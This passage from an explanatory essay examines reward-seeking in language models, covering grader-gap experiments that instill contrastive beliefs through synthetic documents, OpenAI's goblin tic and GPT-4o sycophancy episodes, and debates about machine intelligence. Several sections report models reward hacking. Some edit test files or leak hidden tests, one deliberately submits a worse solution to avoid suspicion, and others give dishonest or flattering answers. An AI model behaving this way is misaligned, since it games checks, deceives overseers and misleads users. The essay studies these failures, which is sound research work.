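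Researchers disagree about whether such an agent responds to the coin at all. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that its internal state does not represent the coin, but Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that ignores it completely. In either case, "the agent wants the coin" was a natural description during training but predicted the wrong behaviour afterwards. "The agent wants to reach the right-hand end" predicts the behaviour better, but so does "the agent has a habit of moving right".

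Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, removed the problem with a small change to the levels. They spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level during training, and the agent could then find coins placed anywhere. The people who design the levels therefore strongly influence what the agent learns, but neither of the "wants" sentences mentions them.

### Replies to the 2022 essays

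Both essays predate reasoning models, which companies train with a great deal of reinforcement learning on code and other checkable tasks. Some of the objections readers raised at the time look stronger now.

Part of the disagreement was about which algorithms the argument covers. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a forum question about the dispute, the writer gwern had argued that reward is the target for a broad range of them. For example, a program that plans by comparing the future scores of its possible moves aims at a score as it acts. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods. This limit does little to weaken his argument about chatbots, although a network trained with policy gradients could in principle learn to plan this way.

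A commenter on Ringer's post observed that developers can build a system that receives its reward as an input, though they usually don't. So "models don't get reward" is true of the usual design, but not of every possible system.

Other readers drew the opposite conclusion from the point about selection. Graders make mistakes, and when they do, a model that aims at the score will score higher than one that aims at the intended task. A long training run with an imperfect grader should therefore push models towards aiming at the score. The coin agent could not have learned to do this because it had no way to represent a grader, but a chatbot might.

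That possibility depends on pretraining. Turner's argument assumed that an agent learns to do its tasks long before it knows anything about rewards, so thoughts about reward come too late to become its main motive. But a language model is trained on text about reward functions, graders and programs that exploit them before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in his essay that he had not yet analysed this case, and he later accepted that it weakened his argument. It also weakens Ringer's remark that a learned goal will obviously not be to get more reward because the model never sees the reward. A model can learn from pretraining text what graders tend to reward, and aim for that without seeing the reward itself.

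### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

An agent can hack its reward without any idea of a grader. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. It kept scoring because its designers had given points for the wrong thing. The coin agent's failure was different, because it lost the reward when it ran past the coin.

Some cases involving chatbots look less innocent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos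 got unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Højmark and colleagues work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor watching the model in use. This definition is broader than earlier ones, which usually covered only reward during training. Reward-seeking can also vary with the setting, so a model might be reward-seeking when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

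By this definition, reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model might learn to add a marker that skips difficult tests, and do so every time, without representing a grader. And a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as its grader rewards the right things. This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a model that follows its grader gives the same answers as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader and those intentions agree.

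### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Reading a model's chain of thought is one way to look for reward-seeking, and it sometimes turns up striking examples. Højmark and colleagues asked one OpenAI model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. However, the researchers chose their transcripts because they were striking, and a chain of thought often doesn't match the final action. A model can also respond to what it has learned about graders without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

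Telling a model in the prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well either, because some models treat such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5 did, and it submitted code in the user's preferred style. It might have done so to satisfy the user or because it guessed that the testers wanted to see this.

The researchers therefore changed what the models believed through further training. They had a language model write thousands of false documents, such as news articles, company style guides and academic papers, all set in a world where a certain claim was true. They then trained models on these documents in the same way as in pretraining. One set claimed that OpenAI's automatic graders reward "list comprehensions", a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. Another claimed that the graders reward the longer alternative, a "for-loop". Both work, so neither is obviously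 the right answer. The researchers did the same with two similar choices, between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors. The documents described what people and graders preferred, but not how AI models behaved, because a model might have copied any behaviour they described.

An early version of the experiment changed models' beliefs about one party at a time, and it failed. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favored comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership supported EU law and began writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader scores highly may infer that users like it too.

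The final design sets the grader against someone else. The researchers make two copies of the same model. One copy trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and, say, users prefer for-loops. The other trains on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then write code for the same tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account that Højmark and colleagues published on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives the measure as

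Grader gap = rate<sub>*f*</sub>(*G*<sub>*f*</sub>, *D*<sub>¬*f*</sub>) − rate<sub>*f*</sub>(*G*<sub>¬*f*</sub>, *D*<sub>*f*</sub>)

Here *f* is a feature such as comprehensions, and ¬*f* is its opposite. *G* is the grader, *D* is the opposing party, and the subscripts show what each prefers in the documents. The first term is how often the first copy's code has the feature, and the second term is the same rate for the second copy. With invented numbers, if the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 25%, the grader gap is 45 percentage points. A model unaffected by either party's preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap.

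To compare across features and tasks, the researchers convert each rate *r* to log-odds, ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), before subtracting. This corrects for the limited room that rates near 0% or 100% have to change. For example, a rise of nine percentage points is 0.36 in log-odds from 50% to 59% and 2.40 from 90% to 99%.

The grader gap, like Anthropic's "desperate" pattern, is a mechanistic measurement that researchers describe using words for mental states. Critics of the word "belief" can replace it with "information from the documents that affects the code" without changing any result.

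### The grader gap during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, copies saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these are not the models the public used. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of parties and two directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. They then measured coding style on 14 kinds of task.

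On average, the models sided with the grader more strongly at the end of the run than at the start, whichever party opposed it. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against the leadership, how strongly they favored one side changed comparatively little. So the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

The increase varied a good deal between tasks. It was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise to a supervisor. It was smaller on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, where some pairs showed an uncertain effect or a slight decrease. The researchers don't know why, though models may have recalled the documents less often on those tasks.

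The researchers concluded that the rise was not explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or by any of the other alternatives they checked, such as longer chains of thought giving those checkpoints more chances to recall the documents. The flat results for the other parties do not by themselves rule out better absorption, because a model that had slightly favoured the grader all along would show a larger gap once it remembered the grader's preferences better.

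They also ran tests in which finishing a task required dishonesty. The documents now described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader much more than the early one's did. This is more worrying than a preference for one kind of quotation mark, because developers would object to the dishonest answer.

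All of this evidence about the course of training comes from one run of one model family. Outsiders would find it hard to reproduce because it depends on OpenAI's internal checkpoints.

### Testing the method on models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models whose tendencies they already knew, because nobody knows in advance how reward-seeking o3 is. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. With the grader set against users, for example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points.

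The results were less convincing for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three kinds of task when the user and grader conflicted. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training rather than to the method, and point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. The extra training did move the results towards the user, and the researchers' explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

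A further check used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A task counted as solved if the code passed its tests, and both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

| Model | Grader gap before this training | Grader gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
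| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the three opposing parties. The false documents never mentioned editing test files, so a habit of only editing test files would not explain why the gpt-oss-120b model changed its coding style to suit the grader. Redwood already had the impression that this model had become more reward-seeking than the Kimi model, and the measurements are consistent with that. The gaps also grew on most of the other tasks, though the Kimi results on the promise task were small or negative and very uncertain.

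The researchers treat the larger gap both as a sign that the method works and as a discovery that training models to hack rewards makes them more reward-seeking. These two uses are in some tension, because each assumes what the other is meant to show. The three versions with known loyalties give some independent support for the method, but they too had only a little training and may have learned just surface patterns.

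The method also has limits that apply to every result. Training on the documents creates a new model, and the researchers did not broadly compare it with the original on unrelated prompts. Each reported rate comes from a single training run, although five repeats of one setting differed by only 4 points at the end. Most of the tasks are short and simple. The researchers also left out some influences that might affect a model more than any of the four parties, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. If the documents about the grader were more persuasive than the others, they would inflate individual gaps, including the 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b. That would not as easily explain the rise from 33 to 86, because the same documents produced both figures.

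Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that does not depend on false documents. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal pattern associated with the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the pattern helped the model earn reward, though the suppression may instead have lowered reward by damaging something else.

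These findings are consistent with the update rule, since the models still never receive their scores as input. But the rule also strengthens any computation about the grader that leads to higher scores, and Turner had already made the same point about people's thoughts of reward. There is now evidence that such computations exist in some large models and grow during training. In the coding-style tests, the model follows the grader's preference on quotation marks but finishes the task in either style. That still falls far short of Turner's "reward optimizer", which would give up the task for a higher score.

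### When "cheat" is accurate

In everyday use, "cheat" suggests knowingly breaking a rule. Applied to a model, the word can describe a learned shortcut, behaviour that depends on beliefs about a grader, or a conscious wish to win.

Claiming that a model has learned a narrow shortcut requires the least evidence. The boat that went round in circles had learned one, and so has a model that always skips difficult tests. "Cheat" describes the output fairly well, since the code passes without doing the job, but the model doesn't have to represent any rule. The word also leaves out the developers, whose check accepted the shortcut. The same kind of training can strengthen habits that nobody would call cheating, such as flattering users or often mentioning goblins.

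Behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader is closer to what people mean by cheating. The evidence supports this description for the late o3 checkpoints and for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b. Changing what these models had learned about the grader changed what they did, even when somebody else wanted the opposite. This was more than a fixed habit, which would not have reversed when the documents did. The evidence is weaker for released chatbots, since companies add safety training that these o3 checkpoints lacked.

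None of these experiments shows that a model consciously wants reward, since a system with no experiences could have a grader gap of 86 points. The measurements also don't show whether a model follows its grader for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), which treats reward-seeking as one form of a wider tendency, gives a reason to expect models to follow the grader for its own sake. A model with a hidden long-term goal needs extra reasoning for cases where satisfying the grader wouldn't serve that goal. If those cases never arise in training, the extra reasoning might gradually disappear. This is an argument about what training is likely to produce, and nobody has yet confirmed it by looking inside a model.

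In Anthropic's adding-up test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly took a shortcut, and it described the property of the test lists that made the shortcut possible. Noticing that property doesn't show that the model was aiming for a grader's approval. Researchers could test for that by training two copies of the model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, graders would count only passed tests while users rejected such shortcuts, and in the other, graders would reject the shortcuts while users cared only about passed tests. If the copies took shortcuts when graders rewarded them, and avoided them when graders didn't, it would be reasonable to say that the model cheated to satisfy its grader. Until someone runs that experiment, saying that the model cheated is defensible as a description of the code, but we can only guess whether it wanted the reward.

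## Two odd habits traced to reward signals

Critics say that talk of a chatbot's personality hides the decisions of the people who tuned it. OpenAI has published the causes of two odd habits in its models, constant mentions of goblins and excessive flattery, so we can compare such talk with the decisions behind them. Both habits involved a reward signal that OpenAI had chosen, though OpenAI intended neither habit.

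### The search for the goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly "overfamiliar", and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though a rare word can rise that much and still be rare. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

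A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more noticeable. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and a description of ovens as "filthy little goblins". This time OpenAI looked at which conversations the mentions came from. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and each one added different instructions to the system prompt. Under the "Nerdy" instructions, ChatGPT was to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and use playful language to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

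Those two shares are enough to work out how much more common goblins were under Nerdy. If ChatGPT gave *N* responses containing *M* mentions in total, then

Mentions per response under Nerdy = 0.667*M* / 0.025*N* ≈ 26.7 *M*/*N*

Mentions per response elsewhere = 0.333*M* / 0.975*N* ≈ 0.342 *M*/*N*

Responses with the Nerdy setting mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without it. But ChatGPT gave 39 times as many responses without the setting, so those contained about half as many mentions as the Nerdy responses, or a third of the total. Switching Nerdy off could therefore remove at most about two thirds of the mentions.

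OpenAI took the concentration as a sign that the models had not simply picked up an internet fashion, which would have spread more evenly. It suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. With the help of Codex, its coding tool, it compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal stood out, the one designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, this signal tended to score the creature outputs higher. (The percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't tell us how much higher the scores were.)

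The comparison leaves some doubt about whether the word "goblin" itself raised the score. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answer again would settle the question, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. The distinction may not matter much for explaining the habit, because training strengthens whatever regularly accompanies a high score, as it did with the agent that ran past the coin.

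The reward also can't explain why the model first used goblin metaphors, because reinforcement learning only reshapes outputs that a model already produces. Something in earlier training made goblins a likely metaphor. OpenAI doesn't say what, but it acknowledges that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

### How the goblins got out of the Nerdy setting

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the biased scores explained the goblin mentions there but not the one-third that came from elsewhere. To investigate the rest, the company tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

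To use invented numbers, if goblin mentions rose from 40 to 80 per 1,000 responses under Nerdy, they would rise from 0.5 to about 1 without it. Goblins would still be far more common under Nerdy, but training in one setting would have changed the others. This is possible because every setting uses the same weights and only the instructions differ, so an update made under one prompt can also affect responses under others.

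OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often later in training. Developers then used some of the model's own outputs as fine-tuning examples, which made goblins even more likely. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words. It has not said how much of the spread came from this reuse and how much directly from the rewards.

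The search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a word count alone can't identify a tic. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of such habits, defines a tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the context requires, which someone has to read the sentence to judge.

The increase was much less uniform in the released products than in OpenAI's training samples. PC Gamer reports the change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality.

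| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

The two findings are compatible, since one follows a model through training and the other compares two releases. But "nearly the same proportion" would have been a poor forecast of what users saw, because the Nerdy rate rose about fortyfold while the default rate less than doubled.

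OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even after Nerdy was gone. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction, reproduced in Willison (2026), forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. It appeared twice in the same prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who liked the goblins.

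### Could anyone have predicted the spread?

OpenAI designed the reward, knew the update rule and had all the data, but it still had to measure the habit's spread after the fact. Outside researchers have since tested what makes such a habit spread or stay contained. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins and fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on them. They repeated the training with 15 different system prompts and tested each trained model under the prompts not used in its training.

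How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others. When the researchers trained with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt instead, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the rest. One would guess the opposite from OpenAI's experience.

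The models' earlier training may explain the difference. Averaged over three training prompts, the rate under other prompts was 0.4% after goblin training. The researchers then repeated the training on a model they had already taught to mention goblins with no system prompt. The earlier training had brought its rate under other prompts to 46.4%, and the new training raised it to 68.0%. So if a model already has a habit by default, training that habit in one setting seems to make it grow in other settings too. OpenAI's models were already mentioning goblins outside Nerdy, and the company was reusing outputs as training data, so something similar may have happened there. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues used examples rather than rewards and trained far smaller models than OpenAI's.

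They also found a way to predict part of the result before training. They fed each model 10,000 web texts under a given prompt and averaged its internal activity at the last input token to get what they call a persona vector. The further this vector was from the average with no system prompt, the more the habit was confined to its training prompt. Across the four habits they studied, the mean correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers say this distance can be used to rank training prompts by how far a habit is likely to spread, but not to forecast how far a particular habit will spread.

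The spread was easier to contain than to predict. Adding a penalty for changing how the model answers without a system prompt cut Qwen3-4B's goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. Developers would not always want to contain this kind of spread, because it can also be useful. OpenAI has reported that rewarding beneficial behaviour in a single domain also improves a model's honesty and safety in domains it was not trained on.

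### "Obsession" and reward scores

| The goblins in human terms | The goblins in mechanistic terms |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's nerdy personality became obsessed with goblins, got out of control and kept bringing them up in other conversations. | OpenAI wrote a playful prompt and a reward to go with it. The reward tended to score answers with creature words higher. Training made such answers more likely under other prompts too, and OpenAI fine-tuned later models on some of them. |

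The investigation started from the human account. Users complained that the model was "overfamiliar", a criticism of its manners, and they could not have complained about a reward signal they had never heard of. But the complaint was imprecise, and the goblins were found because one researcher asked to add two words to the check. Finding the cause required comparing reward scores, and OpenAI needed the mechanistic account to know which signal to remove and which data to filter.

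The word "obsession" also leads readers to expect the wrong pattern. A person obsessed with goblins would presumably mention them in any mood, but mentions fell under the Efficient and Professional settings. The emergency remedy fits the human comparison better, because it was a plain English sentence that one might say to a colleague who kept bringing up the same subject.

Of these articles, Gizmodo's comes closest to hiding OpenAI's decisions behind talk of personality. Its headline says the Nerdy personality "Got Out of Control", which suggests that Nerdy escaped its makers, but Nerdy was a set of instructions and a reward that OpenAI had written. Engadget's headline, *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, mentions both the obsession and the company's decision. Mother Jones wrote of "obsessing" but also attacked OpenAI for seeking less regulation while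 it was still learning how its own models work.

Mechanistic wording can also leave people out. One sentence in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* says that a reward signal "accidentally favored creature metaphors" and mentions no people. Such wording can also be wrong. Mother Jones explained that human evaluators had ranked the playful answers highly, but OpenAI's account does not say that people produced the scores. OpenAI used both kinds of language. It wrote that the goblins "kept multiplying" and that the model gets "more comfortable" producing the tic, but it also wrote that "we unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors, which correctly places responsibility on the company.

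### The update that flattered users

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company considered this a safety problem because people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

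During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

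An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model produces a candid answer and a flattering one.

| Answer | Primary signal | User feedback | Total, weighted 90:10 | Total, weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Training favours the candid answer when the primary signal has most of the weight. Weighting the two signals equally makes training favour the flattering answer, even if nobody intends it and both signals score the answers exactly as before.

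The published explanation is less certain than the one for the goblins. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

However, there was good reason to suspect user feedback in advance. Sharma and colleagues first published a study of five models, including GPT-4, in 2023. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, answers that matched a user's stated view often got higher preference ratings, and optimising for those ratings could make answers less truthful. OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". In this case, someone who knew what was being rewarded could have predicted the direction of the change, if not its size.

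### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's general behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This second test had a built-in weakness because such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on that feedback will also do well in the test.

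Later research suggests that both results were to be expected. In 2026 work that Wu and colleagues also review, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with 2,405 people and found that advice validating their behaviour made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

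The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model and reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, so the company had only the testers' vague unease to weigh against its positive numbers. It released the model, and later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, considers this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

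OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and removed the whole update, including any parts that might have been harmless. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other metrics look good.

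### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

| The flattery in human terms | The flattery in mechanistic terms |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT became a people-pleaser. It wanted users to like it, so it praised and agreed with them when it should have objected. | OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' clicks. Along with other changes, this probably weakened the main signal, and training made agreeable answers more likely. OpenAI released the result because test users liked it. |

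Here the human account was more useful than in the goblin case. Searching for the word "goblin" finds most of the goblins, but no single word identifies flattery. Someone has to judge whether the praise was deserved, which requires a concept like sycophancy. Developers can then turn the concept into a measurement. Anthropic, for example, defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and uses an automated audit to score its models from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. If OpenAI had had a test like this in April 2025, it might have had a score to support its testers' unease.

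The mechanistic account helped with a different problem, avoiding a repeat. A developer who knows that the training signal and the trial both relied on users' approval has a reason to distrust a trial in which users liked the model. The explanation that "the model wanted to be liked" doesn't give the developer that reason.

OpenAI's two statements are the best evidence here for the critics' claim. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described adjustments to the model's "default personality" that had produced "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. In it, OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback but did not mention the new reward signal, the weakened primary one or the testers' doubts. Someone who read only that statement would have had little idea which decisions went wrong. The second statement included all these details and still said that the model "aimed to please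 the user". Willison, who had found the first statement thin, welcomed the second and called the episode an "AI personality bug", a phrase that mentions personality while making clear that engineers are responsible for it.

Human-like wording and disclosure varied separately, and the missing facts hid OpenAI's decisions more than the word "personality" did. Because only OpenAI had the reward scores, a journalist who avoided all words for mental states and wrote that a reward signal had caused the goblins would have been guessing until OpenAI published its findings.

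## Intelligence, understanding and reasoning in large models

"Intelligent", "understands" and "reasons" describe a model's abilities rather than its habits, as "obsessed" and "people-pleaser" do, so assessing them depends partly on what happens inside the network. In January 2026 Bender and Inie wrote that even flawless performance of a task that people associate with intelligence does not make a system "intelligent". A month later, in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. Much of this disagreement is about what "intelligent" means.

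### Three meanings of "intelligent"

Chen and colleagues are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main argument, which is that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson, in a University of California article, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have already reached the lower two tiers.

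François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued instead in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this standard, a system that needs a million examples is less intelligent than one that needs three, even if both end up equally skilled. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks infants and models must learn in different ways because an infant's experience is so much smaller than the billions of words a model learns from.

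Bender and Inie's sentence makes sense only if "intelligent" means having something like a mind. The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends this use in the same comment thread. He argues that a large enough look-up table of prepared answers could handle any typed conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He thinks we credit other people with intelligence because we have reason to believe they produce their answers in roughly the way we do. The idea that conversation reveals a mind is centuries older than the first machine to test it. Freire and colleagues trace it to Descartes, who thought that using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought.

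So Bender and Inie could accept every result that Chen and colleagues cite and still decline to use the word "intelligence". But neither side keeps to one meaning. Chen and colleagues argue from performance, then write that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence", comparing the change to the revolutions of Copernicus and Darwin. Performance alone would not call for that comparison. Another commenter, Daniel Story, notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it human-centred bias to require control of a body. Bender and Inie also write that human-like wording over-sells a system that is likely to under-deliver, which is a prediction about performance. Test results can count against that prediction, but not against the claim about minds.

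"Understanding" can be divided in a similar way. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a framework that separates accounts of understanding based on ability from those based on internal models. A system that succeeds on tests might understand in the first sense but not the second, if it lacks an adequate internal model of the subject. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) reviews evidence from animals, chatbots and the history of testing, and concludes that it is increasingly hard to treat humans as uniquely intelligent, although chatbots still have limited perceptual and social awareness.

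### From "trained to predict text" to "only predicts text"

The best-known argument against the mental words starts from training. Developers train the network to predict the next token, the argument goes, so predicting tokens is all it does. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recalls that people dismissed early language models as "stochastic parrots" and "autocomplete on steroids". (Lin points out that "stochastic parrots" was originally shorthand for a broad critique of the size, data and harms of these models. The claim that they stitch words together without meaning was only one part of it.)

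The premise is incomplete for chatbots, since companies also train them with reinforcement learning. Even for a base model, the conclusion doesn't follow. People disagree about what calculation produces the model's output, and neither the training objective nor the form of the output specifies that calculation.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the sceptical view of that calculation. On this view, a language model is a huge version of an older program called an n-gram model, which counts how often each word follows a given short sequence. After "The best pet is a", it would compare its counts for "dog" and "cat" without any understanding of pets.

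A table of how often each token sequence appears in the training text would have no data for most sequences of even five tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, such sequences, and a training text of 15 trillion tokens can contain at most one in 20 billion of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but ordinary users also write new sentences, and a model that continues them sensibly must be using something more general than counts of whole sequences. Serious sceptics accept this and suppose that the model relies on many shallow rules of thumb.

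Keller and Eisenmann think that the sceptics confuse a simple objective with simple processing. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, they write, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, noting that evolution's principles are simple but the mechanisms it produces are intricate. Turner had used evolution to make a different point, that training for reward need not produce a model that wants reward. The two uses are compatible, because both depend on the difference between what a process selects for and what it produces.

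The analogy with evolution has limits. Evolution also produced bacteria and grass, so a simple objective can lead to complex processing but doesn't guarantee it. Evolution also had no examples of intelligent behaviour to copy, whereas a language model trains on the written results of billions of people's thinking. It might reproduce many of those results without the thinking behind them. The analogy therefore refutes the claim that a text predictor *cannot* understand, but gives little reason to believe that a particular one does.

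*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising the next-token penalty can produce a model whose text cannot be distinguished from the training text by any test with limited computing power. Training a model to predict one token at a time can therefore be enough for it to reproduce the structure of longer passages. The theorem covers only the text the model produces and leaves open whether the model produces it through understanding.

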